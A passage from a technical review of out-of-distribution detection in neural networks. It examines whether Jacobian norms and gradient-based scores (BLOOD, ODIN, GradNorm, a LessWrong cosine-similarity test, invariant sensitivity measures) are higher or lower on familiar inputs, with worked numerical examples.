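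Recent work on vision models partly fits this pattern. *Mysteries of the Deep* (2025) compares OOD detection from different layers, without using Jacobians, and finds that for most architectures detection works best near the final layer and worse in the early layers. *Local Diagnostics of Continuous Normalizing Flow for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) is closer to BLOOD's technique. It probes the Jacobian with random directions in a flow model, which transforms data step by step into simple noise. It keeps the direction of each response, whereas BLOOD keeps only the squared size. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) also uses local flatness to detect OOD inputs.

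*Geometric Decoupling* (2026) reports that, in image generators, steps along the path through the generator's internal code are larger under OOD conditions than under normal ones at every point of the path. This agrees with the smoothness view, but its purpose was to diagnose unstable image generation, and the inputs are codes rather than images. *Representation Trajectories Matters* (2026) is closer to BLOOD's original idea because it follows an image's representation from layer to layer through a vision model. Adding this layer-to-layer path to the final representation improved OOD detection by an amount that depended on the architecture and the kind of shift.

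## The view that networks respond more strongly to familiar inputs

The opposite view is that networks respond more strongly to familiar inputs. A classifier lowers its loss by telling its training images apart, so it learns to respond to the differences that matter among them, such as the shape of an ear or the presence of wheels. It gains nothing by responding to differences that never affect a training label. An unfamiliar image contains few of the patterns the network has learned to use, so small changes to it should have little effect on what the network computes. A detector built on this view flags inputs where the local mean of the Jacobian norm is low.

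A single ReLU unit shows how this could happen. Suppose training has produced a unit that responds to a vertical stroke by adding two neighbouring pixels and subtracting a threshold, h = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1.5). On a digit where both pixels are 0.9, the unit is on and its gradient is (1, 1), with a norm of 1.41. On an unfamiliar image with pixels of 0.9 and 0.1, the sum is 1.0, so the unit is off and its gradient is zero. Cube noise with a radius of 0.1 does not switch the unit on or off in either case, so the local means are 1.41 and 0, and both local variances are zero. If an OOD image leaves most units off, the whole network will hardly react to noise.

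This view predicts low sensitivity only for OOD inputs that lack the features the network has learned. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) considers a classifier that has learned only to tell trucks from cars. Such a network has no reason to learn what sets a dog apart from both, which fits the view's assumption that networks learn only what their task requires. But the dog may share some of the features that distinguish trucks from cars, and the network may then confidently label it a truck. The units for those features are active, so the dog's Jacobian norm need not be low.

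This view also doesn't establish which of two effects dominates on familiar inputs. A network can respond strongly to the difference between a cat's ear and a dog's while ignoring a slight shift of the whole photograph. The Jacobian norm sums over all input directions, so the combined effect has to be measured.

### A test that uses only the model's weights

An informal version of the idea appears in *how 2 tell if ur input is out of distribution given only model weights*, which a user named dkirmani posted on the discussion site LessWrong on 5 August 2023. The post's test records a network's intermediate representation of an image, changes the image slightly, and records the representation again. It then computes the cosine similarity of the two vectors, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and falls as the angle between them grows. In this test, a lower similarity means that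 the input is more familiar.

dkirmani took the representation from the third-last convolutional stage of an image network and argued that the choice of layer doesn't matter. The test needs no labels, training data, loss function or derivatives, only two runs of the network.

The fall in cosine similarity is closely related to a Jacobian norm. Let h be the representation of x, J its Jacobian with respect to x, and u a small nudge. The representation moves by about Ju, but only the part of that movement perpendicular to h changes its direction. If P is the projection that keeps this part, the angle is about ‖PJu‖/‖h‖. Since the cosine of a small angle θ is about 1 − θ²/2,

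1 − cosine similarity ≈ ‖PJu‖² / (2‖h‖²)

Averaging over noise u with covariance s²I replaces ‖PJu‖² with s² times the squared Frobenius norm of PJ. The test therefore measures sensitivity relative to the length of the representation. If noise moves a representation by 1 at a right angle to its original direction, its cosine similarity to the original falls to 0.995 when the original has length 10, and to 0.894 when it has length 2.

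This division can make the test misleading. In a ReLU network without bias terms, halving every pixel value halves the length of h but leaves J unchanged, so the same noise causes about four times the fall. The test would therefore rate a dim copy of a photograph as more familiar than the original. A network with bias terms may not follow this rule exactly, but changing the brightness or contrast could still affect the result for reasons unrelated to familiarity.

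dkirmani's explanation is that a network works by discarding information. Inputs that differ before a ReLU may be identical after it. To concentrate on relevant questions, such as whether an image shows a truck or a lizard, the network gives irrelevant differences less room in its representation. Unfamiliar regions of input space end up "pinched" and familiar ones "expanded", so a nudge moves the representation further in the familiar regions.

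A commenter objected that a network may change quickly in some parts of the training distribution and slowly in others, which would seem to break the measure. dkirmani replied with the pinching account, which gives a reason for familiar inputs to have larger falls on average, but the objection concerns the spread around that average. Suppose the falls are spread evenly between 0.01 and 0.10 for ID images and between 0.01 and 0.05 for OOD images. The ID average is then nearly twice the OOD average, as the pinching account predicts, but the AUROC is only 78%, and a threshold that accepts 95% of the ID images also accepts about 89% of the OOD images.

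The post's evidence is four images, which are too few to show how large the overlap is. The OOD examples were photographs that dkirmani had scribbled on in an image editor. The same commenter thought the difference between the first two pictures was small and hard to judge from so few. If two images were familiar and two altered, chance alone would rank both familiar ones above both altered ones one time in six. dkirmani also pointed to another user's replication in language models, but neither test includes an error rate.

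When another commenter listed six papers on OOD detection, dkirmani answered that each either needed a dataset or just relied on classifiers being less confident on OOD inputs. But *Sample-free white-box out-of-distribution detection for deep learning* (2021) had already proposed scores for a given network that need no samples. Two months after the post, *Out-of-Distribution Detection by Leveraging Between-Layer Transformation Smoothness* introduced BLOOD. This method also needs only the weights, but in it high sensitivity counts as the sign that an input is OOD.

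Later work supports using a network's intermediate layers, but not the claim that any layer works. *Leveraging Intermediate Representations* (2025) argues that intermediate representations are often more informative than logits for OOD detection, and that specific hidden layers can work well by themselves. The cosine test provides no way to choose those layers without examples.

### Embeddings that vary more on familiar data

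Nguyen, Aldea and colleagues (2025) provide more formal support in *Stochastic Embeddings*. They found that under random perturbations, ID data have a higher variance than OOD data in the embedding space (the space of a network's internal representations). They explain the difference with high-dimensional geometry and use it to improve OOD detection. Restricting the embeddings to a sphere of radius 1 separated the two groups better. Like the cosine test, this restriction ignores the length of a representation.

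If the random disturbance is noise on the input, a high embedding variance corresponds to a high local mean of the embedding's Jacobian norm, not a high local variance of that norm. The method also draws on Bayesian approximations, which usually randomise a network's weights or units instead of its input. To the extent that the embedding variance comes from randomising the network, the result is about sensitivity to changes in the network and supports the view about inputs only indirectly.

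Anthony Nguyen is also the first author of the 2026 Fisher-Rao paper, which found higher sensitivity on OOD inputs. The direction of the difference evidently depends on what one perturbs and what one measures. *Investigation into using stochastic embedding representations for evaluating the trustworthiness* (2026) examines embedding variances as a check on the Fréchet Inception Distance, a common quality measure for image generators. On ImageNet images altered at various strengths and on other datasets, the sizes of several variances correlated to "varying degrees" with how far the images were from the training data. How well an embedding variance tracks familiarity may therefore depend on the setup.

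### Larger input gradients in ODIN

The best-known measurement of larger gradients on familiar images is part of ODIN, a detector that Shiyu Liang, Yixuan Li and R. Srikant introduced in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*. ODIN modifies the softmax baseline by dividing the logits by a temperature T, often 1,000, before applying softmax, and by adjusting the image slightly to raise the top class's probability.

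Let S(x) be the largest softmax probability at temperature T. ODIN replaces x with

x̃ = x + ε sign(∇ log S(x))

where the gradient is with respect to the pixels and ε is a small step size. Every pixel moves by ε in whichever direction raises the score. To first order,

log S(x̃) ≈ log S(x) + ε‖∇ log S(x)‖₁

where ‖·‖₁ is the sum of absolute values. The adjustment therefore turns a difference in gradient size into a difference in score. For example, suppose that an ID and an OOD image both have a score of 0.60, with gradient norms of 200 and 50. With ε = 0.0012, the ID score rises to about 0.76 and the OOD score to about 0.64, and a threshold can now separate them.

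This only helps if ID images have larger gradients. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, Liang and colleagues found that CIFAR-10 images tended to have larger gradient norms than most OOD images at temperature 1,000. When they compared ID and OOD images with equal softmax scores, the ID images still had larger norms on average, both at temperature 1,000 and at the ordinary temperature of 1.

At a temperature of 1,000, the class probabilities are almost equal, so ∇ log S is close to 1/1,000 of the difference between the top logit's gradient and the average gradient of all the logits. Saturation therefore can't explain the result. The result is direct evidence about input derivatives, but only for one combination of the logits. Other combinations also contribute to the full Jacobian norm and could behave differently.

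The table gives some of ODIN's results in percent. The softmax columns are for the unmodified baseline.

| Network and training data | OOD images | FPR95, softmax | FPR95, ODIN | AUROC, softmax | AUROC, ODIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet, cropped | 34.7 | 4.3 | 95.3 | 99.1 |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet, resized | 82.2 | 44.3 | 70.4 | 90.7 |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet, resized | 45.6 | 25.5 | 91.0 | 92.1 |
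| DenseNet, 80 classes of CIFAR-100 | The other 20 classes | 84.1 | 81.1 | 76.6 | 77.8 |

These were very large improvements for 2017, except in the last row. There, the OOD images came from the same collection as the training images and differed only in class, and ODIN barely improved on the baseline. The result was much the same with a Wide ResNet, where the AUROC rose from 79.2% to 80.4%.

The improvements also can't be attributed to the gradient difference alone, because raising the temperature helped even without any change to the image. Adding the image adjustment helped further on most datasets. Liang and colleagues chose both T and ε using 1,000 held-out images from each OOD dataset, so the main results depend on having examples of the inputs to be detected. However, they reported that the choice of tuning images seemed unimportant.

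ODIN did less well on larger images. Huang, Geng and Li (2021), in *On the Importance of Gradients for Detecting Distributional Shifts in the Wild*, tested it on a ResNet trained on ImageNet, with four OOD datasets covering plants and animals, scenes, and textures. Its average AUROC was 82.56%, compared with 79.29% for the softmax baseline and 82.74% for the energy score. The energy score uses no gradients, so ODIN's gradient step brought no visible advantage over a simpler method on this benchmark.

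### GradNorm and gradients with respect to weights

Huang and colleagues proposed GradNorm, a detector that treats a large gradient as a sign that the input is familiar. GradNorm holds the input fixed and differentiates with respect to the network's weights. It differentiates the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the softmax output from a uniform distribution, which is zero when all C classes have probability 1/C and grows as the prediction becomes more confident.

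GradNorm works best with the weights of the last layer, where the score has a simple form. Let aᵢ be the features that enter this layer. The derivative of the divergence with respect to logit j is pⱼ − 1/C, and the derivative of that logit with respect to the weight on feature i is aᵢ. Summing the absolute values of all the products gives

score = (Σᵢ |aᵢ|) × (Σⱼ |pⱼ − 1/C|)

The GradNorm score is large when the features are large and the prediction is far from uniform. Neither factor contains a derivative with respect to the input. Two images with the same features and the same prediction therefore get the same score, even if noise hardly changes the network's response to one and completely changes its response to the other. This means GradNorm's success is not direct evidence that the Jacobian norm is higher on familiar inputs.

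Whether familiar inputs produce larger gradients also depends on the loss. Suppose a two-class network gives its top class a probability of 0.999 on one image and 0.6 on another, and the two images have equal feature norms. With the uniform target, the second factor is 0.998 for the confident image and 0.2 for the uncertain one. With the ordinary classification loss and the predicted class as the target, the factors are 0.002 and 0.8, so the confident image has the much smaller gradient. Huang and colleagues observed this reversal on ImageNet, where ID images had larger gradients than OOD images with the uniform target and smaller ones with the predicted class. ODIN also uses the predicted class, but its high temperature makes the probabilities nearly uniform for every image, which removes the effect of confidence.

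GradNorm performed well as a detector on the ImageNet benchmark, with an average AUROC of 86.31% and an FPR95 of 54.70%, compared with an FPR95 of 71.03% for the energy score. The feature factor alone had an AUROC of 74.65% and the prediction factor alone had 81.66%, so both contributed to the combined score. With a DenseNet, GradNorm's AUROC advantage over the energy score shrank to less than one point. Among five ResNets of different sizes, its AUROC fell from 84.63% for one of the smaller models to 78.89% for one of the largest.

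A commenter on dkirmani's post compared the cosine test with an earlier weight-gradient method by Jinsol Lee and Ghassan AlRegib, which trains a separate classifier on gradients from ID and OOD data. As with GradNorm, the comparison is loose because dkirmani perturbed the input. Huang and colleagues also reproduced Lee and AlRegib's method, using random noise in place of real OOD data, and GradNorm's FPR95 was 15.45 points lower.

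### Outputs that drift towards a constant

If a network gave the same output for all unfamiliar inputs, its Jacobian there would be zero and the view would be right by definition. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) reports that real networks' predictions often move towards a single value as inputs become more OOD. This value is usually close to the best prediction a network could make without seeing the input, which the paper calls the optimal constant solution. For a classifier, this is the frequency of each class in the training data, which is 10% per class for CIFAR-10.

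They tested this on eight datasets of images and text with three loss functions. To measure how far a test set was from the training data, they trained a small model to tell the two apart. Its average score is 0.5 if it can't distinguish them and 1 if it always can. As this score rose, the networks' predictions generally came closer to the constant. Networks trained to predict a mean and a variance gave larger variances under stronger shift, as the constant solution requires. Outputs simply shrinking towards zero can't explain this increase.

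Kang and colleagues traced the drift to the features. In networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10, they measured the squared norm of the signal after applying each layer's weights, comparing normal images with increasingly rotated or noisy ones. In the later layers, the signal weakened as the shift grew, and a smaller share of the representation lay in the directions the weights amplify most. The remaining signal came mainly from the bias terms, which alone produced an output close to the optimal constant. This is consistent with GradNorm's feature factor, which relies on OOD images having smaller features.

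The link from small features to a small Jacobian is weaker than it looks. In a ReLU network without bias terms, the logits at x equal J(x)x. Their length can't exceed g(x)‖x‖, so

g(x) ≥ ‖f(x)‖ / ‖x‖

If an image has length 10 and its logits have length 20, the network's Jacobian norm at that image must be at least 2. For an OOD image of the same length whose logits have length 2, the minimum is 0.2. Large outputs therefore require the network to be sensitive around familiar inputs, which is an argument for the view. However, small outputs on other inputs allow low sensitivity without guaranteeing it. For example, the function f(x₁, x₂) = 3x₁ has an output of 3 at (1, 0) and 0 at (0, 1), but its Jacobian norm is 3 at both points. The output at (0, 1) is 0 because the function doesn't depend on x₂, but noise in x₁ still changes the output as much as it does at (1, 0).

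Kang and colleagues' theory describes a similar situation. They show that training deep ReLU networks as binary classifiers favours weight matrices that are nearly of rank one, so each layer responds to almost a single direction. A representation outside that direction nearly vanishes in the next layer. But the derivative of a linear layer is its weight matrix, whatever the representation, so the collapse of the signal doesn't flatten the function unless the ReLU units also switch off.

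For a network's output to drift, it has to change somewhere between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. Suppose a classifier gives the right class a probability of 0.95 on a clean photograph and 0.10 after heavy distortion. The probability has to fall by 0.85 along any path between the two images, and an image where it falls steeply may have a higher softmax Jacobian norm than either end. The network could therefore be more sensitive to moderately shifted inputs than to familiar or very unfamiliar ones, even if it behaves exactly as Kang and colleagues describe.

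The drift doesn't occur for some inputs. Kang and colleagues name adversarial inputs, which are deliberately altered to mislead the network. The drift also doesn't occur when an input is scaled up without limit, since Hein and colleagues showed that confidence then grows. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020) proves that large ReLU networks trained by gradient descent approach a linear function along any direction from the origin. The Jacobian of the logits then settles at a fixed value, which may be higher or lower than its value near the training data.

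## What decides the direction of the signal

The two views are based largely on measurements of different derivatives. Novak and colleagues found lower norms near training images when they differentiated the softmax outputs. ODIN uses the gradient of the log-softmax score at a high temperature, BLOOD uses the derivatives of the steps between layers, and the cosine-similarity test uses the direction of a hidden representation. Given two inputs, one of these quantities can be larger for the first while another is larger for the second, so both views can be right about the same network.

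### From logits to probabilities

Write z for the logits, p for the softmax probabilities and J for the Jacobian of the logits. Differentiating the softmax formula gives

∂pᵢ/∂zⱼ = pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) if i = j, and −pᵢpⱼ otherwise

These derivatives form the matrix A = diag(p) − ppᵀ from the earlier chain-rule formula, where diag(p) has the probabilities on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The Jacobian of the softmax outputs is therefore AJ.

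How much A shrinks the Jacobian depends on the prediction. The absolute values in row i of A sum to 2pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). For a symmetric matrix, the largest such sum limits how far the matrix can stretch any vector. If the top class has probability 1 − δ, with δ at most 0.5, then

g of the softmax outputs ≤ 2δ(1 − δ) × g of the logits

With a top probability of 0.999, the softmax norm is at most 0.2% of the logit norm, however steep the logits are.

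An undecided prediction can also shrink the Jacobian. When all m classes have probability 1/m, the softmax Jacobian equals the logit Jacobian with its average row subtracted, divided by m, which is 10 for CIFAR-10 and 1,000 for ImageNet. The matrix A is largest when two classes each have a probability of about 0.5. An OOD input whose prediction drifts towards the class frequencies, as Kang and colleagues observed, may therefore have a low softmax norm even if its logit Jacobian is still large.

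The logit norm has a different weakness. Adding the same function to every logit changes no probability but does change J. In the small network worked by hand earlier, the logit Jacobian had rows (1, 2) and (2, 0) and a squared norm of 9. The average row, (1.5, 1), contributes 2 × 3.25 = 6.5 of that. Across the border, the average row contributes 22.5 out of 25. The remainder is 2.5 on both sides, so the whole jump in the norm from 3 to 5 came from a part that can't affect any prediction. Subtracting the average logit from every logit before differentiating removes this part.

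### The log-softmax gradient

Let k be the top class, S its probability at temperature T, and qⱼ the probability of class j at that temperature. Then log S = zₖ/T − log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T), and its gradient with respect to the input is

∇ log S = (1/T) Σⱼ qⱼ(∇zₖ − ∇zⱼ)

The term for j = k is zero, and every other term carries the probability of a rival class as its weight. At T = 1, a saturated prediction leaves the rivals almost no probability, so this gradient vanishes too. Taking the logarithm doesn't prevent saturation; the high temperature does. When T is much larger than the gaps between the logits, every qⱼ is close to 1/m, and

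T ∇ log S ≈ (1/m) Σⱼ (∇zₖ − ∇zⱼ)

The weights no longer depend on confidence, so the gradient can stay large for a prediction that is almost certain.

Temperature also changes which competing classes affect the gradient. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* shows the logits for a CIFAR-10 photograph of a dog, where the logit for "cat" is close to the top one and those for "car" and "truck" are far below. The gradient mostly reflects the difference between dog and cat at T = 1, but gives the difference between dog and truck equal weight at T = 1,000.

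The large-T expression is the gradient of the top logit's average margin over the others, up to a factor of (m − 1)/m. Liang and colleagues found that this margin tends to be larger on CIFAR-10 images than on OOD images. For inputs of the same length in a ReLU network without bias terms, a larger margin raises the minimum possible size of its gradient, just as larger logits raise the minimum possible Jacobian norm. Their networks have terms that act as biases, so this is only a plausible reason for the larger gradients.

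They also found larger gradients on familiar images at T = 1 when they compared images with equal softmax scores. With two classes, the gradient norm at T = 1 is (1 − S) times the slope of the logit gap, so if the scores are equal, any difference in the norm must come from the slope. With ten classes this is only approximately true, because the leftover probability can be divided among the other classes in different ways. Still, the result suggests that logit differences were steeper on familiar images in that network.

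### Saturation in a two-class example

Let p = σ(w·x) = 1/(1 + exp(−w·x)), where w is a fixed vector with norm 10. The logit gap w·x has gradient w everywhere. The probabilities p and 1 − p have gradients p(1 − p)w and −p(1 − p)w, so the softmax Jacobian norm is 10√2 · p(1 − p).

| Logit gap | p | Softmax Jacobian norm | Norm of ∇ log p, T = 1 | 1,000 × norm of ∇ log p, T = 1,000 | Norm of the gap's gradient |
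|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 5 | 5.000 | 10 |
| 6 | 0.9975 | 0.035 | 0.025 | 4.985 | 10 |
| 20 | 0.999999998 | 3 × 10⁻⁸ | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 4.950 | 10 |

Suppose a typical ID input has a logit gap of 6. An OOD input on the decision boundary has about 100 times the softmax norm of that ID input, and an OOD input with a gap of 20 has about a millionth of it. A detector that flags high norms catches the OOD input on the boundary but misses the one with the large gap, on which the network is overconfident. The network is also overconfident on the scaled-up noise images of Hein and colleagues.

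Averaging over noise changes this only slightly. Cube noise with a radius of 0.1 gives the logit gap a standard deviation of about 0.58. If w is spread over many pixels, the local mean at a gap of 6 rises only from 0.035 to about 0.041.

In this model, the softmax norm depends only on confidence and falls as confidence rises, so it ranks inputs exactly as the softmax baseline does and has the same AUROC. A high AUROC for the softmax norm is evidence about smoothness only to the extent that it exceeds the baseline's.

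In a real network, the slope of the logit gap also varies from input to input. Suppose an ID input has a gap of 6 and a slope of 10, while an OOD input has a gap of 2 and a slope of 5. The softmax Jacobian norms are then 0.035 and 0.74, so the softmax output is less sensitive at the ID input, even though the logit gap is twice as sensitive there. Softmax saturation probably explains some of the drop in Jacobian norm that Novak and colleagues saw around training images that the network fitted perfectly, although their count of region borders shows that the hidden layers changed too.

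The size of the last layer's weights can reverse the ranking of ID and OOD inputs. For example, an ID input with a gap of 6 and a slope of 10 has a softmax norm of 0.035, while an OOD input with a gap of 4 and a slope of 1 has a norm of 0.025. Doubling the last layer's weights and biases changes no predicted label, but it doubles the gaps to 12 and 8 and the slopes to 20 and 2. The norms fall to 0.00017 and 0.00095, so the OOD input now has the higher norm. Once a classifier gets all its training images right, it can lower its loss further just by enlarging its logits, so the direction of the signal may depend on when training stopped.

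### Layers, normalisation and units

Differentiating a hidden representation h avoids softmax saturation, but the result then depends on the length of h. Scaling h to length 1, as the cosine-similarity test in effect does, divides its sensitivity by its original length and can reverse the ranking of two inputs. Suppose h has a Jacobian norm of 4 and a length of 20 on an ID input, and a Jacobian norm of 2 and a length of 5 on an OOD input. If noise moves h only at right angles to itself, the Jacobian norms after scaling are 0.2 and 0.4, so the OOD input now has the higher sensitivity. Since OOD inputs often have shorter representations, normalising tends to raise their sensitivity relative to ID inputs.

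Not all normalising layers inside a network have this effect. Layer normalisation, common in Transformers, divides each representation by its own spread. Batch normalisation, common in convolutional networks, uses constants from training when the network classifies a new image, so it rescales a channel's derivatives by the same factor for every input.

Units also affect the local mean and variance. Multiplying all the outputs by a positive constant c scales the local mean by c and the local variance by c², as uniform flattening does. With c = 10, a mean of 3.5 and a variance of 1 become 35 and 100. Multiplying the inputs by such a constant has the opposite effect. If pixel values run from 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1, every derivative is 255 times smaller, and a noise radius of 0.1 becomes 25.5.

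For a single network, a consistent change of units leaves the AUROC of either statistic unchanged, although the old threshold no longer applies. The same change can reorder inputs ranked by the sum of the two statistics. For example, an input with mean 3 and variance 1 has a sum of 4, and one with mean 1 and variance 2 has a sum of 3. Multiplying the outputs by 10 multiplies the means by 10 and the variances by 100, so the sums become 130 and 210 and the order reverses. Rescaling each image by its own contrast can change even the ranking by g alone, because the scaling factor then differs between images.

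### What an invariant measure repairs

Shu and Zhu (2019), in *Sensitivity Analysis of Deep Neural Networks*, object to the Jacobian norm because it changes under rescaling of the inputs or weights. They point out that this distorts comparisons between quantities on different scales, such as pixels and weights, or the weights of different kinds of layer. Their alternative is a ratio. Its numerator is the squared change in a chosen quantity, such as the loss, after a small step. Its denominator is the squared distance that the predicted probabilities move, as measured by the Fisher information matrix

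G = Σᵧ pᵧ (∇ log pᵧ)(∇ log pᵧ)ᵀ

The measure is the largest value of this ratio over all directions of the step. Rescaling the inputs changes the numerator and denominator by the same factor. Shu and Zhu prove that no smooth, invertible change of coordinates affects the measure.

The two-class example shows what this invariance costs. Take −log p as the chosen quantity. Its gradient is −(1 − p)w, and G = p(1 − p)wwᵀ. For a step h, the ratio is

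(1 − p)²(w·h)² / (p(1 − p)(w·h)²) = (1 − p)/p

The vector w cancels out. The same happens with m classes if the gradients of the m − 1 logit differences are linearly independent, as they normally are when there are many more pixels than classes. For the predicted class, the invariant measure then depends only on that class's probability, and it ranks inputs exactly as the softmax baseline does. It solves the problem of units by discarding the slope. Some loss of this kind is unavoidable because a change of coordinates can stretch input space around any point, making the function there arbitrarily steep or flat.

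A less drastic correction is the relative sensitivity g(x)‖x‖/‖f(x)‖. It still contains the slope, and multiplying all inputs or all outputs by a constant leaves it unchanged. However, it depends on where zero lies, so shifting the pixel scale to make mid-grey zero would change every image's length ‖x‖ and therefore affect the correction.

Shu and Zhu compared their invariant measure with the norm of the loss gradient on simulated MNIST outliers. They made each outlier by overlapping two digits of different classes and labelling the result at random as one of the two. They added 2,700 of these to 54,000 ordinary training images and trained the networks further. The two methods' ROC curves were almost the same. Their measure had better precision, the share of flagged images that really are outliers, which matters when fewer than 5% of all the images are outliers. This is weak evidence about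 OOD detection, because both scores used the images' labels and the outliers were part of the training set.

They also compared the invariant measure on training and test images. For a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, using the predicted class, its 95th percentile was 0.064 on training images and 0.678 on test images. A threshold that accepts 95% of the training images would reject 20% to 25% of the test images, even though they come from the same distribution. If a detector's score depends on confidence, its threshold therefore needs to be set on in-distribution images that the network wasn't trained on.

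### Penalising the Jacobian during training

Developers can also change the signal deliberately. Jacobian regularisation, in the version of Hoffman and colleagues, adds a penalty to the training loss:

(λ/2) × the average of g(x)² over the training batch

where g is the norm for the logits and λ sets the strength. The penalty applies at the training images. If the network responds by flattening only their surroundings, it should strengthen a detector that flags high logit norms. But the network may flatten everywhere, as a linear model must, and the detector then gains nothing.

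The penalty can even raise the softmax norm. Halving the logits in the two-class example reduces the gap from 6 to 3 and the slope from 10 to 5. The softmax norm then rises from 0.035 to 0.32, because the prediction is less saturated.

Eydenberg, Khanna and Custer (2020), in *Effects of Jacobian Matrix Regularization on the Detectability of Adversarial Samples*, tested whether the penalty helps two detectors recognise deliberately altered CIFAR-10 images. One applies the Mahalanobis distance at every layer. The other uses local intrinsic dimensionality, which estimates how fast the number of neighbouring representations grows with distance. They trained both detectors on examples of a simple attack, the fast gradient sign method, which moves every pixel a fixed amount in the direction that raises the loss. They also tested the detectors on more sophisticated attacks.

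The paper concludes that regularisation improved detection in nearly all cases, but its figures are more mixed. The table gives results for the dimensionality detector with a small convolutional network trained from scratch. The Carlini-Wagner attack searches for the smallest change to an input that produces a chosen wrong label.

| λ | Accuracy on clean images | AUROC, Carlini-Wagner | Average size of change, Carlini-Wagner | AUROC, fast gradient sign | Average size of change, fast gradient sign |
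|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 79.3% | 79.5% | 1.39 | 65.1% | 1.66 |
| 0.01 | 77.2% | 84.5% | 2.78 | 56.0% | 1.66 |
| 1 | 57.1% | 79.4% | 8.59 | 51.7% | 1.66 |

The Carlini-Wagner attack has to make larger changes to fool a flatter network, which makes them easier to detect. The fast gradient sign attack makes changes of the same size whatever the network, and the detector got worse at finding them when the network was flatter. An ordinary OOD photograph is like the fixed-size attack in that flattening the network doesn't make the photograph more unusual. Regularisation might therefore make natural OOD images harder to detect, at least for detectors that rely on differences between representations.

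On high-confidence Carlini-Wagner attacks, the penalty changed the direction of the signal. For a fine-tuned version of the small network, the dimensionality detector's AUROC was 0.1% without the penalty, which is almost perfect separation with the wrong sign, and 99.5% with λ = 0.01. For a fine-tuned ResNet-34, the Mahalanobis detector's AUROC was 100% at λ = 0.005, 53.4% at 0.1, 98.3% at 0.5 and 16.7% at 1. A sign chosen for one network can therefore be wrong for a slightly different one. Neither detector uses a Jacobian norm, so we can't use these results to predict how the local mean would behave.

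### Bounding sensitivity from both sides

Flattening a network too much creates a different problem. If its features ignore a difference between an ID and an OOD input, no later calculation on those features can recover it. Wilson, Fischer and colleagues (2022), in *SAFE*, describe this problem, known as feature collapse, and a two-sided condition meant to prevent it:

L₁‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ ≤ L₂‖x − x′‖

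Here h maps inputs to features, and L₁ and L₂ are positive constants. The lower bound keeps the features of different inputs apart, while the upper bound stops small, irrelevant changes in the input from moving the features too far.

Three methods are designed to meet this condition. DUQ (deterministic uncertainty quantification) penalises input gradients whose size differs from a target, and scores an input by the distance from its features to the nearest class centre. SNGP (spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process) and DDU (deep deterministic uncertainty) both use residual connections, which add a block's input to its output, and spectral normalisation, which limits how far each weight matrix can stretch a vector. SNGP adds an output layer whose uncertainty grows with distance from the training features, while DDU estimates the density of training features around the input's features.

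The residual connection gives the lower bound. Suppose a block computes x + r(x), and r never multiplies a distance by more than a factor c < 1. By the triangle inequality, the block multiplies every distance by a factor between 1 − c and 1 + c. With c = 0.5, three such blocks in a row multiply distances by between 0.125 and 3.375. Without the added x, the block could map all inputs to the same point.

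A large Jacobian norm cannot replace the lower bound. The function h(x₁, x₂) = 10x₁ has a Jacobian norm of 10 everywhere, yet it maps (1, 0) and (1, 5) to the same value. If one input is ID and the other is OOD, neither the features nor the Jacobian can separate them, because both are identical at the two points.

Enforcing both bounds also limits how much the Jacobian norm can vary. If the condition holds, the Jacobian stretches each of the d coordinate directions by a factor between L₁ and L₂, so g lies between L₁√d and L₂√d. With L₁ = 0.5 and L₂ = 2, the norms at any two inputs differ at most fourfold. The training that makes distances between features informative thus leaves less variation in g for a detector to use. In practice the bounds are rarely this strict. A network with fewer features than inputs must be insensitive to some input directions, which violates the lower bound, and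 a ResNet-50 reduces 150,528 pixel values to 2,048 features.

Wilson and colleagues apply the idea to object detectors, networks that locate and name several objects in an image, without retraining them. They cite evidence that residual connections keep a network sensitive even without spectral normalisation, and that batch normalisation produces unusually large activations on OOD images because its constants come from ID data. They therefore take features from the layers that combine residual connections with batch normalisation. A ResNet-50 has four such layers. They train a small extra network to distinguish the features of clean training images from those of the same images after a fast gradient sign attack.

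With OpenImages as the OOD data, this reduced FPR95 from 48.3%, the previous best, to 17.7%. The result supports choosing layers for their sensitivity, but it doesn't show whether ID or OOD inputs have the higher norm, because the extra network learns its own decision rule from the features.

### Noise in language models

A language model's input is a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Tokens are discrete, so neither the noise nor the Jacobian is defined for them. The model's first step replaces each token with a vector of numbers, its embedding, and all later computation is continuous. Researchers can add noise to the embeddings or to the hidden states that later layers compute from them. The noisy vectors usually match no actual token, so the test measures how the model responds to small changes in a text's vectors, not how it responds to similar texts.

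Noise in the embeddings passes through the whole model, but it makes the norm depend on the length of the text. The squared Frobenius norm adds up contributions from every position. If each position contributes 1, a text of 100 tokens has a norm of 10 and one of 400 tokens has a norm of 20, so a detector could flag long texts as unfamiliar. Dividing the squared norm by the number of tokens removes this particular effect. The noise radius also needs adjusting to the typical size of the vectors, which can differ between layers.

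At the other end of the model, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Confidence*, study the final hidden state h, from which the model predicts the next token. The logits are Wh, where each row wᵢ of W belongs to one token in the vocabulary. If oᵢ is the probability of token i and μ = Σⱼ oⱼwⱼ is the average row, then row i of the softmax Jacobian is oᵢ(wᵢ − μ), and

g² = Σᵢ oᵢ² ‖wᵢ − μ‖²

With two tokens, this reduces to the formula from the two-class example. Liu and colleagues define a prediction's stability as a fixed tolerance, set to 1 in their experiments, divided by g. To first order, this is how large a change in h can be before the probabilities move by more than the tolerance.

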